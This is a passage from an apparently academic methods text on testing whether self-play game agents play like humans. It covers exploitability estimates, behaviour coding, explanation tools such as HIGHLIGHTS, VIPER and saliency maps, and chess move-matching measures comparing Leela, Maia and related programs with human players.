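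The distinction also complicates tests of physical common sense. Firestone discusses a set of simulated tasks based on animal experiments and warns that an agent's failures are hard to interpret without considering what else could have hindered it. An agent that goes to the wrong cup may not understand hidden objects, or it may not recognise a cup of an unfamiliar colour. Running the same task with the sphere in plain view helps separate the two explanations.

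Success can mislead in the opposite way, because players with different competence can behave alike. The scripted defender in the network study patches weak spots as an engineer would, but it does so by following a single line of code.

### A template for a testable claim

A claim of likeness can take this form: in these situations, this policy resembles these people, playing under these conditions, at this level, and does so more closely than a simple alternative. The table applies this form to the defenders in the network study. Its figures and groups are suggestions for a study that nobody has yet run.

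| Part of the claim | Network-defence case |
| --- | --- |
| Policy | The final defence policies from all five self-play runs |
| Situations | 200 game states from scenarios 1 and 2, drawn at random |
| Sense of common sense | Expert wisdom, as listed by security professionals who have not seen the agents play |
| Level of likeness | Spread of moves, sorted into hardening the target, patching a weak spot elsewhere, improving detection and anything else |
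| People | 30 security professionals, with 30 novices for contrast |
| Conditions | Everyone sees the defence values but not the attacks, has practised the game, and earns money only for winning |
| Simple alternatives | The scripted rule that patches the weakest spot, and an untrained network |
| Results that would count against it | The policies differ from the professionals by more than the professionals typically differ from one another; or the scripted rule comes just as close to them; or the policies neglect the listed practices |

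Reaction speed needs no adjustment because the players take turns. Experience can't be equalised because each training run contained 20 million rounds. The study should therefore also report whether people's play was still changing at the end of practice.

The researchers should fix the categories and cut-offs before they look at any games. The comparison with the scripted rule is the hardest test to pass. Both the rule and the trained policies might play much as professionals do, simply because patching weak spots is the obvious thing to do in this game. The policies would then follow expert wisdom, but self-play would have made them no more like professionals than the one-line scripted rule already is.

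## Establishing what the trained policy does

Before comparing the network defenders with security professionals, researchers need an accurate account of what the defenders do. The account can be inaccurate if training had not settled on a strategy and the behavior it describes was temporary, or if the researchers relied on a handful of games that happened to look good.

### Checking that there is a strategy to describe

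Learning curves plot reward or win rate during training. If a curve is still rising or swinging, as in the third scenario of the network study, the policy is still changing. A flat curve is weaker evidence that the policy has settled, because it doesn't rule out cycling. The policy's choice of moves can also change without affecting its results when several moves are equally good.

Researchers should repeat training with several random seeds, which set the network's starting weights and the chance events in each run. Separate runs can produce different strategies of similar strength, just as chess programs can end up playing different openings. The network study used only five seeds. A pattern that appears in 55 per cent of all possible runs still has about a 5 per cent chance of appearing in all five (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). The runs also share their reward, network design and settings, so a pattern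 common to all of them may disappear when one of these changes.

Playing the final policy against old checkpoints, the copies saved during training, can expose cycling, where the policy beats the version from an hour ago but loses to the one from yesterday. *ApproxED* (2023) describes cycling or divergence as the usual problem with earlier methods for finding equilibria, so this check is worth the small effort. It can't reveal a weakness that none of the checkpoints exploits. Researchers should also count behaviours at each of the last few checkpoints, since a policy can keep winning while its strategy changes, as happened with agents trained on hide-and-seek.

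### Estimating exploitability

A policy may beat every opponent in its training pool and still lose badly to a new one. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) warns that tests against fixed opponents can reward brittle agents, which profit from one opponent's odd flaws while remaining open to attack themselves. It measures exploitability as

e(π) = (1/n) Σᵢ [ max uᵢ(π′ᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(π) ]

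where n is the number of players, uᵢ(π) is what player i earns now, and the first term is the most that player could earn by switching to any other strategy π′ᵢ while the others stay as they are. If both players in rock-paper-scissors pick rock half the time and the other options a quarter each, e = 0.25, because each earns 0 now and could earn 0.25 by always picking paper.

In small games, a computer can calculate a policy's exploitability exactly. For large games, *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) proposes freezing the policy and training an exploiter, a new agent that uses search and is trained only to beat it. The exploiter's winnings are a lower bound on exploitability, since a better exploiter might win more.

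Their tests on two small games, where they could also calculate exploitability exactly, show why win rates are not enough to judge a policy. They trained a standard learning algorithm for 100,000 games of Leduc poker, a simplified form of poker. The resulting policy was slightly more exploitable than a player who picks moves at random (4.78 against 4.74, adding up both players' possible gains). A near-equilibrium player beat it by 0.72 a game, only about 30 per cent of what a best-responding opponent could have won, so judging by that match alone would have badly underestimated the policy's weakness.

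The method can miss weaknesses that exist. In chess, the exploiter learned to beat a version of an AlphaZero-style agent saved early in training, but no later version. Timbers and colleagues think the exploiter never won a game by chance and so had nothing to learn from. Its failure is weak evidence that the agent was close to perfect, because the agent could not beat Stockfish above difficulty level 5.

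In Go, the exploiter succeeded by steering games towards final positions that the computer's scoring counted as wins for the exploiter. Human players would have removed the dead stones and given the game to the other side. So it is worth watching the games behind an exploitability figure before deciding what kind of weakness it measures.

More recent work has made both approaches more practical. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé et al., 2025) released exact calculations for five large games and used them to compare algorithms over more than 7,000 training runs. Methods designed for hidden-information games did no better than generic ones such as PPO, the algorithm in the network study. The network study's use of PPO is therefore no reason to distrust its policies, though each trained policy still needs its own check. For games too large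 for exact calculation, *NashPG* (2025) tested each saved checkpoint by training a fresh exploiter against it for 10,000 updates. It also ran 1,024 direct games against each rival method.

Two policies with low exploitability can still play quite differently, because a game may have many equilibria. Exploitability is also a very coarse measure in chess or Go. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong program with one losing line is exactly as exploitable as a program that always resigns, so they also look at how much training an opponent needs to learn to exploit a program.

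### Describing play without picking the best games

The simplest way to avoid flattering examples is to choose the games at random. The sample should cover every seed and both sides of the game, and it needs to be larger to catch rarer behaviour. If a policy does something foolish in 5 per cent of games, a researcher who watches 20 of them has a 36 per cent chance of never seeing it (0.95²⁰). With 60 games, the chance falls to about 5 per cent.

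The researchers next write a coding scheme, a set of rules for labelling what happens in a game. They fix it before they watch the sampled games, though they may use other games to draft it. A rule such as "the attacker scans and then exploits" is too loose. A usable rule might be "the attacker hits a node it has already scanned, using the attack type for which the scan showed the lowest defence value". The scheme also needs a label for moves that fit no category, or coders will force odd moves into familiar categories.

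A computer can apply a rule this exact. Vaguer labels, such as "defends where an attack is likely", need two people who work separately and don't know whether they are watching a trained agent, a person or a random player. Their raw agreement can mislead when one label is very common. Suppose each coder applies the label to 90 of 100 clips and they agree on 84. Two coders who assigned labels at random in those proportions would agree on 82, because 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this:

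κ = (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.11

Here 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, so these coders are barely agreeing at all.

Counts also need a comparison. In the network game, a defender that chooses at random raises one of the target's defence values on about 20 per cent of its moves. A trained defender that does so on 25 per cent has hardly learned to protect the target, even if researchers can find many clips of it doing so. Similarly, a count of 40 patched weak spots means little without the number the defender could have patched.

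A researcher can also examine the policy directly, without playing games. *BXRL* (2026) defines a behaviour as a measure on the policy's action probabilities. For the network defender, one could average the probability of hardening the target across 200 fixed situations. This takes little compute, and chance events in a game can't affect the result. But the average describes behaviour only in the chosen situations. If the trained policy never reaches half of them in play, the average will include moves that training never shaped. Counting the situations the policy visits in play can reveal this problem.

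Some of the randomness in a policy may come from the training method. Soemers, Piette and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Policies from Self-Play with Policy Gradients and MCTS Value Estimates*, point out that a network trained to copy a search, as AlphaGo Zero's was, also copies the search's exploration of less promising moves. They wanted to extract strategies that people could read, so they trained networks on the search's estimates of each move's value instead. In a range of board games, the resulting policies were less random and at least as strong. An occasional strange move from a network trained to copy a search may therefore be left over from the search's exploration rather than part of the network's strategy.

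### Following teammates in Capture the Flag

*Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) is one of the few studies to describe trained agents systematically and apply the same description to people. This DeepMind study used the video game Capture the Flag, in which two teams try to carry each other's flag back to their own base, on maps that change from game to game. Thirty agents trained by playing with and against each other for about 450,000 games, a method related to self-play. Agents trained by plain self-play with a reward only for winning learned nothing here, so the 30 agents also received internal rewards for events such as picking up a flag, with weights that changed during training.

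The researchers described the agents' behaviour in five steps:

1. They recorded 1,000 games for each agent they analysed, with two copies of the agent playing two scripted bots.
2. They cut the games into two-second clips and described every moment with 56 yes-or-no features, such as whether a teammate was visible or who held a flag.
3. A neural network compressed each clip into 128 numbers.
4. A statistical model sorted the clips into 32 clusters without any human labels.
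5. The researchers looked at what the clips in a cluster had in common and gave some clusters names, such as "teammate following", "opponent base camping" (waiting in the enemy base for the flag to reappear) and "home base defence".

How often each cluster occurs gives a behavioural fingerprint, which the researchers also computed for human players. They compared fingerprints using the Hellinger distance, which is

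H = √(1 − Σ √(pᵢqᵢ))

where pᵢ and qᵢ are the shares of time that the two players spend on behaviour i. It runs from 0 for identical fingerprints to 1 for players with no behaviour in common. If one player splits its time evenly between attack and defence and another attacks 90 per cent of the time, the distance is about 0.32.

The human players' behavioural fingerprint most closely matched that of the agent after 200,000 training games, less than halfway through training. Following a teammate became very common around the middle of training and then mostly disappeared, while defending the home base returned towards the end. The agents kept improving and finished well above strong human players. Anyone who inspected them halfway through would have reported a familiar, cooperative habit that the final agents had largely dropped.

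This method leaves researchers much less room to choose flattering examples than hand-picking a game does, because the clusters come from all the clips and each has a count. Researchers still chose the 56 features and the number of clusters, and they named the clusters after seeing them. Even the fingerprint closest to the human one may be far from it. The people in the study played most of their games in mixed teams of humans and agents, while the agents' clips came from games against bots. If the human clips came from those mixed games, some of the distance between humans and agents is due to the different teammates and opponents they had.

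Two-second clips also miss longer patterns. Jaderberg and colleagues asked two professional game testers to beat a pair of agents on one fixed, complicated map. The testers mapped the routes the agents usually took and planned flag captures that avoided them. After six hours they were winning consistently. On maps that changed every game, the testers won only 25 per cent of the time. The agents' habit of taking certain routes was part of their strategy, but the fingerprint could not capture it because a route across a map takes longer than two seconds.

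### Summaries of important moments

Few people will watch a thousand games, so researchers have looked for ways to choose what to show. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, select the moments when the choice of move matters most. They define the importance of a situation s as

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

where Q(s, a) is the reward the agent expects if it takes action a and then follows its policy. In the counter game, a trained player facing four counters wins by taking one and loses by taking two, so the importance is 1. Facing three counters it loses either way, so the importance is 0.

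The program plays 50 games, calculates the importance of each situation as it arises and keeps the five most important. It shows each one in a clip of 40 consecutive situations, including ten that follow it, and leaves a gap between clips so that they don't overlap.

Amir and Amir tested the summaries with three agents that had learned the arcade game Ms. Pac-Man for different lengths of time. Forty people watched summaries of two agents at a time and picked one to play on their behalf, with a small bonus for choosing the better one. With the summaries, their odds of choosing correctly were 12 times as high as with the opening stretch of play and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. The opening was particularly misleading about the strongest agent, probably because that agent took more risks early on.

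People's confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. In the comparison where HIGHLIGHTS helped most relative to random clips, viewers were no more confident with it. One participant explained a choice by saying, "He went the way I would have." An impression like that, based on five clips, can lead someone to claim that the policy plays like a human.

The experiment also tested whether people could tell which agent was better, which is easier than describing an agent's strategy. The clips are deliberately unrepresentative, so they don't show how often a behaviour occurs. A poorly trained agent may misjudge which moments matter, because the importance scores come from its own estimates. *I Don't Think So* (2021) points out that agents of very different ability can produce similar summaries if they act alike at the critical moments.

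*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still lists HIGHLIGHTS among the main methods, but newer methods do more than choose clips. In *SySLLM*, Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025) used a program to turn 50 games per agent into written descriptions, then asked a language model to summarise the agent's behaviour. They tried this on seven agents in simple grid worlds. The language model's summaries largely agreed with those of six experts. Viewers preferred the model's summaries to clips chosen by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, Amir and Amir's variant of HIGHLIGHTS that selects more varied moments, and were at least as good at recognising which agent was which from the summaries as from the clips.

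Admoni and colleagues acknowledge that language models can invent plausible behaviour. The models have also learned from human writing, so they may supply ordinary human reasons for what an agent does, which is a problem for claims about common sense. One summary described an agent turning towards the nearest key or door and suggested that it was minimising distance. That reason is a guess, though one can count how often the agent turns this way. *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (Terra, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) converts such text into explicit rules, which can then be evaluated.

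### Distilling the policy into a decision tree

A decision tree is a chain of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action. If a tree plays as the network does, a person can follow its reasoning step by step. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, developed a method called VIPER for building one:

1. The trained network plays some games, and the program records each situation and the network's move.
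2. The program trains a tree to reproduce those moves.
3. The tree plays, which takes it into situations that its own mistakes lead to. The program records what the network would have done there.
4. The program adds these cases to the data and samples most heavily from situations where a bad move would cost most. If the network always picks the move it values highest, this weight is the same quantity that HIGHLIGHTS uses.
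5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat, and the program keeps the best tree.

On the video game Pong, VIPER produced a 769-node tree that scored a perfect 21, as the network did. An earlier method, which treated all mistakes as equally serious, needed 7,967 nodes to reach the same score.

A second experiment used a toy version of Pong in which the player only has to keep the ball from falling. A tree of 31 nodes again scored perfectly in test games. Bastani and colleagues then ran an automatic checker that considers every possible start. It found a start, with the ball near the edge of the screen, from which the paddle wobbled back and forth and could miss. The original network didn't have this fault, so a description of it based on the tree would have been wrong there, even though the two had equal scores. Researchers who use a tree should therefore report how often it picks the same move as the network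 in new games, especially in situations where mistakes do the most harm.

Bastani and colleagues designed VIPER to produce trees that a computer could verify, but people can't always read them. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that VIPER's trees are too deep for anyone to work through. Self-play adds another difficulty, because a VIPER tree gives only one action per situation. A good rock-paper-scissors policy picks its moves at random, but a VIPER tree extracted from it would always play the same move. *MAVIPER* (2022) extends the method to games with several learning agents, and *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) introduces measures for judging logical rules extracted from trained policies.

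### Saliency maps and a test of them

A saliency map is a heat map showing which parts of an image affect a network's output. One method blurs a small patch of the screen, runs the network again and records how much the network's scores for the possible actions change. It repeats this across the screen and colours each patch by the size of the change.

It is easy to read intentions into these maps. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, and a good tactic is to open a tunnel through the wall so that the ball bounces around behind it. If the map lights up around the tunnel, a viewer might naturally conclude that the agent has learned to aim there.

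Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, found 46 claims based on saliency maps in 11 papers. Only three came with further experimental evidence. They then tested three such stories themselves, using versions of the games in which they could change the situation directly:

- **The tunnel in Breakout.** They slid the whole brick pattern sideways. If the agent recognises tunnels, the highlight should follow the tunnel. Instead it grew weaker when the pattern moved left and stronger when it moved right.
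- **The score in Amidar, a maze game.** The maps highlighted the score display. Atrey and colleagues froze it, made it count down, reset it now and then, or filled it with random numbers. The agent did worse to varying degrees, but the highlight hardly changed.
- **The enemies in Amidar.** Nearby enemies seemed to light up more, as if the agent were watching them. Measurements found no consistent link between an enemy's distance and its highlight, and moving enemies closer or further away had almost no effect.

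"Exploratory Not Explanatory" concludes that saliency maps are useful for suggesting explanations but can't confirm them. In Amidar, for example, a person could play just as well with a broken scoreboard. The agent evidently depended on the score display in some way, and only changing the display revealed how much.

In the Breakout test, the highlight didn't follow the tunnel, which undermines the map as evidence of what the agent was aiming for. But the test didn't measure where the ball went, so the agent may still have been sending it through the tunnel. Counting the shots that went through the tunnel would test this directly.

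Saliency maps can still show which pixels matter to the agent's decision, provided they pass some checks. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (2021) tests whether the highlighted pixels influence the decision, and whether the map changes when the network's learned weights do. Whether the agent treats those pixels as a tunnel is a separate claim, which Atrey and colleagues recommend stating in full: which objects are highlighted, what the agent has supposedly learned about them, and what behaviour should follow.

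The same kind of test is easy to run in the network game, even though it has no screen to blur. One can lower a single defence value, leave everything else unchanged and check whether the defender becomes more likely to patch that spot.

### What to record

| Record | Signs that the description is unreliable |
| --- | --- |
| Learning curves and behaviour counts for every seed | Only the best run appears, or the counts still change between the last few checkpoints |
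| The version that played: last network or average, with or without search, random or most probable moves | Results from different versions stand side by side as if they described one policy |
| Estimated exploitability and how long the exploiter trained | The policy has met only its training opponents, or one failed exploiter is the sole evidence that it is safe |
| The opponents and starting situations | The behaviour disappears against a different opponent |
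| How many games the researchers sampled, and how | There are examples but no counts |
| The coding scheme, when the researchers fixed it, and the coders' agreement beyond chance | The categories appeared after the researchers had watched the games |
| The same counts for a random policy and a simple scripted one | These score about as high as the trained policy |
| How often a tree or written summary predicts the network's move in new games | The only evidence for it is an equal score |
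| What the policy does when someone changes the feature it supposedly responds to | No result could contradict the explanation |

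## Measuring agreement with human moves

Researchers usually measure how closely a policy agrees with people by giving the program each position from recorded human games and comparing its choice with the move the person made. The next position also comes from the human game, even if the program chose a different move, so both always choose from the same situation. Most of this work uses chess, because the website Lichess alone holds more than a billion recorded games.

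### Matching single moves

Move-matching accuracy is the share of positions in which the program's most probable move is the one the human played:

accuracy = (1/N) Σᵢ [aᵢ = hᵢ]

where N is the number of positions, aᵢ is the program's top choice in position i, hᵢ is the human's move, and the bracket is 1 if they are the same and 0 if not.

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg introduced Maia in a 2020 study whose method later work followed. They used nine test sets of 10,000 games each, one for each 100-point rating band from 1100 to 1900. They dropped each player's first five moves because people often play openings from memory, which left about 500,000 positions per set. The table gives each program's best result on any of the nine sets.

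| Program | Where its play comes from | Best accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stockfish, search depth 1 | Expert-written rules and search | 39.1% |
| Stockfish, search depth 5 | The same | 35.4% |
| Stockfish, search depth 15 | The same | 41.1% |
| Leela, weakest version tested | Self-play, early in training | 26.3% |
| Leela, strongest version tested | Self-play, late in training | 46.0% |
| Maia, trained on players rated 1100 | Human games | 50.8% |
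| Maia, trained on players rated 1900 | Human games | 52.9% |

Across all the test sets, the Stockfish versions matched between 33 and 41 per cent of human moves. Leela's results matter most for self-play. Although Leela saw no human games, its agreement with human moves rose by about 20 percentage points as it trained. But even its strongest version matched only 46 per cent, the same as the lowest score of any Maia model on any test set.

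Leela's 46 per cent is well above the 5 per cent that a player choosing at random among 20 legal moves would match. Stockfish at depth 1 is a more demanding comparison. It barely looks ahead, yet it came within seven points of Leela.

Some of the agreement also comes from positions that leave little choice. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that every program's accuracy rose with the gap in quality between the best and second-best moves. Often the only good move is obvious, such as recapturing a piece. We learn little about a program when it matches a human there, just as we learn little when it leaves a multiple of three in the counter game. A study of a self-play agent should therefore report accuracy separately for positions with several good moves.

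### How high the score can go

People who face the same position don't all play the same move. Suppose 60 per cent choose A and 40 per cent choose B. A program that always predicts A is right 60 per cent of the time, and no program can do better unless it has information about who will choose B. Without that information, the highest possible accuracy over a test set is the average, across positions, of the share of people who play the most popular move.

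Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, turn this into a general yardstick. They point out that 55 per cent accuracy would be a triumph in predicting whether a share price will rise and a failure in predicting the motion of a planet. Their measure is

completeness = (E_naive − E_model) / (E_naive − E_best)

where E is the rate of wrong predictions, "naive" is a simple rule such as guessing at random, and "best" is the lowest error anyone could achieve with the same information. In the 60/40 position, guessing is wrong half the time and the best predictor 40 per cent of the time. A model that is wrong 43 per cent of the time is 70 per cent complete.

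To estimate the best achievable error, Fudenberg and colleagues use a lookup table that records what people did in each situation and predicts the most common choice. This needs many people per situation, which would be feasible in the network-defence study proposed earlier, where 30 professionals would face the same 200 game states. But the table has to be scored on people whose choices were not used to build it. If two options are equally popular in the wider population, the more common choice among 30 people will still average 57 per cent by chance, so scoring the table on those same people would make the best achievable error look too low.

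In chess, most positions after the opening occur only once, so a lookup table can't show how predictable human moves are. The best available imitator of human play can be used as the ceiling instead, though the true ceiling may be higher. On the 2020 test set of players rated about 1900, Stockfish at depth 1 matched the human move 39.1 per cent of the time, Leela 46.0 and Maia 52.9. With Stockfish as the naive rule and Maia as the ceiling, Leela is 50 per cent complete, because its score is halfway between theirs. With random choice as the naive rule, Leela is 86 per cent complete, so a completeness figure means little unless researchers name the naive rule.

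Comparing the agent with the typical human choice, instead of each person's actual move, also reduces the effect of individual variation. Leela's strongest version chose the same move as the Maia model for 1900-rated players in 63 per cent of positions. Maia's top choice is only an estimate of what such players usually do, but the figure suggests that many of Leela's mismatches were with people who had played an unusual move.

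The ceiling also depends on what information the predictor has. *Otter* (Kumar, 2026) started with a model given only the current position and the players' ratings. Adding the last 20 moves raised accuracy by 5.24 percentage points, and adding the time control and clock raised it by another 2.38. Most of this information is of no use to a self-play agent, because the best move is the same whether or not the person has just blundered or is short of time. An agent that ignores these things will therefore miss some human moves that an imitator can predict.

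The highest accuracy a model can reach depends on whose moves it is predicting. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) suggest that accuracy levels off at around 50 per cent for weak and intermediate players, whose play is simple but inconsistent. They think strong players are more consistent but harder to model, which would leave more room for better predictors. An accuracy of 50 per cent could therefore be close to the limit for beginners but mediocre for masters.

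### Imitators as a yardstick

Monroe and colleagues compared several recent programs on 884,049 positions from a test set of fast games played on Lichess in 2022. The developers of the program Allie built the test set for *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*. The set leaves out each player's first five moves and moves made with less than 30 seconds on the clock.

| Program | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
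| Maia-3 | 57.1% |
| Allie, with search | 55.9% |
| Allie, without search | 55.7% |
| GPT-3.5, a general language model | 53.7% |
| Maia-2 | 52.0% |
| Original Maia, using the version closest to each player's rating | 51.6% |

Maia-3 uses the Chessformer network design, whose internal features researchers can trace to individual squares. All three Maia generations and Allie learned from human games to predict moves. Their scores show how predictable human moves are and so provide a baseline for a self-play agent's score, but they are not evidence that self-play leads to human-like play.

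Later results suggest that the best imitators now match human moves at similar rates. In *Spending 10 months building the most human-like chess bot*, Marcus (2026) tested three programs on 28,000 positions from September 2026, later than any of their training data. Allie 2.0 matched 57.5 per cent of the human moves, and Maia-3 and Marcus's own Chessbook-1 matched 57.3 per cent. A version of Stockfish weakened to each player's rating matched only 24 to 40 per cent.

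*UniMaia* (Siu and Istead, 2026) tested a recent Leela self-play network without search. On fast Lichess games it matched 41.3 per cent of human moves, compared with 56.4 per cent for Allie. On the original Maia benchmark it matched 43.1 per cent, while the strongest Leela of 2020 had reached 46.0 per cent on its best test set. Leela's gains in strength since then do not seem to have made its moves more like those of ordinary players, although the two studies' methods differ in detail.

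The network matched stronger players' moves more often. In another comparison by Siu and Istead, which included the opening moves, it matched 39.2 per cent of moves in Lichess games and 47.7 per cent in over-the-board tournament games from 2020 to 2024. Allie's score rose much less, from 53.9 to 55.7 per cent. Self-play may have taught the network some of what people learn only with practice, but tournament players also prepare with chess programs, so some of the agreement may come from players copying the programs' moves.

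In *Matilda*, Carlson (2026) corrected Maia-3's predictions using Stockfish's evaluation of each candidate move. For players rated above 3000, the correction and the accompanying training raised accuracy in fast games from 60.1 to 66.1 per cent. For players rated between 2500 and 2800, they made little difference. In Go, a similar correction improved predictions for professionals but not for amateurs. It helped about as much for games from 2014–15, before professionals could study AlphaGo, as for games from 2025. So experts and search programs probably agree partly because both calculate well, not only because experts have memorised the programs' moves.

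Carlson also found that accounts Lichess labels as bots or has flagged for breaking its rules made up 76 to 98 per cent of the unfiltered data above a rating of 3000. At club level there were almost none. Anyone who compares a self-play agent with elite online players has to remove these accounts first, because otherwise the agent may score well by agreeing with other programs.

### Using all the probabilities

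Accuracy uses only the program's top choice. Two other scores use the probability that the program gave to the move the human played. One is the plain average of these probabilities, which Siu and Istead call expected accuracy. On the fast Lichess games it was 30.6 per cent for the Leela network and 44.1 per cent for Allie. The other is based on their logarithms:

average log-likelihood = (1/N) Σᵢ ln p(hᵢ)

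where p(hᵢ) is the probability the program gave to the human's move in position i. Raising e to this power gives the geometric mean of the probabilities, which is easier to read. In Marcus's test it was 27.9 per cent for Allie 2.0 and 27.6 per cent for Maia-3.

A third option is to compare the program's whole spread of moves with the human spread. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between two distributions P and Q is

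JSD(P, Q) = ½ D(P, M) + ½ D(Q, M)

where M is the average of P and Q, and D(P, M) = Σ P(a) log₂ [P(a)/M(a)] measures how far P is from that average. In the 60/40 position, take an agent that always chooses A:

1. The human distribution P is (0.6, 0.4), the agent's Q is (1, 0), and their average M is (0.8, 0.2).
2. D(P, M) = 0.6 log₂(0.6/0.8) + 0.4 log₂(0.4/0.2) ≈ 0.151.
3. D(Q, M) = 1 × log₂(1/0.8) ≈ 0.322.
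4. The divergence is half the sum, or about 0.24 bits.

The scores rank possible agents quite differently in this position:

| Agent's choices | Accuracy | Average probability on the human move | Geometric mean | Divergence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always A | 60% | 60% | 0% | 0.24 |
| A 99%, B 1% | 60% | 59.8% | 16% | 0.21 |
| A 60%, B 40% | 60% | 52% | 51% | 0 |
| Always B | 40% | 40% | 0% | 0.40 |

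The third agent matches the distribution of human moves exactly, but only the geometric mean and the divergence rank it highest. Accuracy ranks it no higher than the first agent, and average probability ranks it lower. If researchers sampled its moves from its probabilities and counted exact matches, it would score 52 per cent and look less human than the agent that always plays A.

The geometric mean is zero if the agent gave zero probability to even one human move, so deterministic self-play policies will almost always score zero. Researchers can avoid this by mixing in a small probability of every legal move before scoring, but they have to report how much they added because the score depends on it.

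Measuring divergence requires many human choices in the same position. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found some chess positions that hundreds of people had faced, but these are exceptions. Researchers can instead pool moves across positions, but this can hide complete disagreement. Suppose every human player attacks in one position and defends in another, while the agent does the reverse. Both attack half the time overall, so the pooled divergence is 0 even though the agent never made the human choice.

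### When accuracy and divergence disagree

In *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*, Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette (2026) adapted Maia-2 to the games of each of 16 leading 20th-century players, including Fischer, Karpov and Kasparov, then added a search of 100 simulations per move. Accuracy and pooled divergence led to opposite conclusions.

They calculated divergence in four steps:

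1. They described each move by the board before and after it, which takes 2,304 numbers.
2. A neural network compressed these to 128 numbers, and a second method reduced them to a point on a flat map.
3. They laid a 15-by-15 grid over the map and counted the share of moves that fell in each cell.
4. They compared the model's shares with the player's.

| Model | Average accuracy | Average divergence from the player |
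| --- | --- | --- |
| Maia-2 | 45.0% | 0.159 |
| Maia-2 adapted to the player | 45.5% | 0.141 |
| Adapted Maia-2 with search | 26.3% | 0.101 |

Search made the model much worse at playing like its target when measured by accuracy, but better when measured by divergence. Sogliuzzo and colleagues suggest that the search may favour the kinds of move a player tends to make, even when it doesn't pick the exact move.

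The divergence measure reflects differences between individual players. It was never above 0.069 between two sets of games by the same player, and never below 0.101 between games by different players. These figures also make the search result look less impressive, because the average model with search had a divergence of 0.101 from its target, about the same as between the two most similar players.

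Sogliuzzo and colleagues warn that some of the improvement may come from smoothing by the search and the compression rather than from a closer match in style. If search makes a model's choices more varied, they will spread over more cells of the grid and may overlap more with any player's games. Comparing each model with players other than the one it imitates would help test this. If search improves the Fischer model's match with Karpov as much as its match with Fischer, the improvement is not specific to Fischer.

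Search does not always reduce accuracy so sharply. In the original Maia study, ten simulations per move lowered accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points. Allie searches longer in positions where a person would think longer, and its search raised accuracy by 0.2 points. Researchers have also kept search close to human play in Diplomacy. The effect evidently depends on how far search can move the program away from its human-trained starting point. A self-play agent has no such starting point, which is another reason to test it both with and without search. Researchers should also use more than one score.

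### Button presses and routes

Exact agreement is a harsher test in games where players act many times a second. In *Stack more levels*, Arimura, Li and Togelius (2026) trained three kinds of agents to play Super Mario Bros. All were rewarded for making progress and finishing levels. Runners had no other reward, while killers also earned points for defeating enemies and collectors for picking up coins and other items. Mario has no opponent, so this was not self-play, but like self-play agents, these agents learned from rewards without human examples. The best collector finished 85.5 per cent of 1,000 unfamiliar levels within ten attempts.

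The researchers then used 95 recordings of human play to check how often each agent's most likely action matched the person's. They also compared how often agents and people used each action overall.

| Training | Average agreement with human actions | Average divergence in overall use of actions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rewards only | 1.5% | 0.643 |
| Rewards, then tuning on human play | 32.4% | 0.218 |
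| Imitation of human play from the start | 39.7% | 0.103 |

Competent play doesn't guarantee human-like button presses. The high divergence shows that the reward-trained agents used a very different mix of actions from people, so they could hardly have often chosen the same action as a person in the same situation. In Mario, two players can press different buttons and still get over the same gap. Chess gives players less of this freedom, because almost any different move changes the game.

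Arimura and colleagues claim only that their agents' actions resemble human ones, and make no such claim about strategy or intent. They also note that exact matching may undervalue plausible actions that differ from the person's. For example, an agent that jumps a fraction of a second after the person did can count as wrong several times in a row. Their agents trained only by imitation agreed most with human moves but played less competently, so a high agreement score doesn't show that an agent plays well.

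Trajectory distances avoid some of these problems by comparing where players go instead of which buttons they press. The simplest is the average gap between two paths at matching times:

average displacement = (1/T) Σₜ |xₜ − yₜ|

where xₜ and yₜ are the two players' positions at time t and T is the number of time steps. Suppose a person walks along a corridor and is at 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 metres at successive moments. An agent takes the same route but sets off one step late, so it is at 0, 0, 2, 4 and 6 metres. The gaps add up to 8 metres, an average of 1.6.

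Dynamic time warping lets one path run faster or slower than the other. It pairs the points in order, using a point more than once if needed, to make the total gap as small as possible. In the corridor the total falls from 8 metres to 2, and the remaining 2 metres come from the last step, which the agent didn't have time to take. This is the better measure for comparing routes, but it would hide a difference in reaction time, which a study of driving might need to detect.

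Average distance from human paths is a misleading measure when people split into groups that act differently. Imagine that half of all drivers pass an obstacle one metre to the left of its centre and half pass one metre to the right. An agent that always passes one metre to the left has an average squared distance of (0 + 4)/2 = 2 from the human paths. An agent that drives straight into the obstacle has an average of only 1, so it is rated as closer to human driving. Researchers should therefore first check which side the agent chooses, then compare its path with those of people who chose the same side.

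### Agreement on mistakes

Good players agree largely because they are both right, so shared mistakes can be more revealing than shared successes. Comparing mistakes in chess requires a definition of one. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg count a move as a blunder if it lowers the player's chance of winning, as estimated from Stockfish's evaluation, by at least 10 percentage points.

Simply counting how often two players are both right or both wrong is as misleading as raw agreement was for the coders who labelled clips. Researchers can again correct for chance with Cohen's kappa, as Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann did in *Beyond accuracy* (2020) for people and image-recognition networks:

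expected agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

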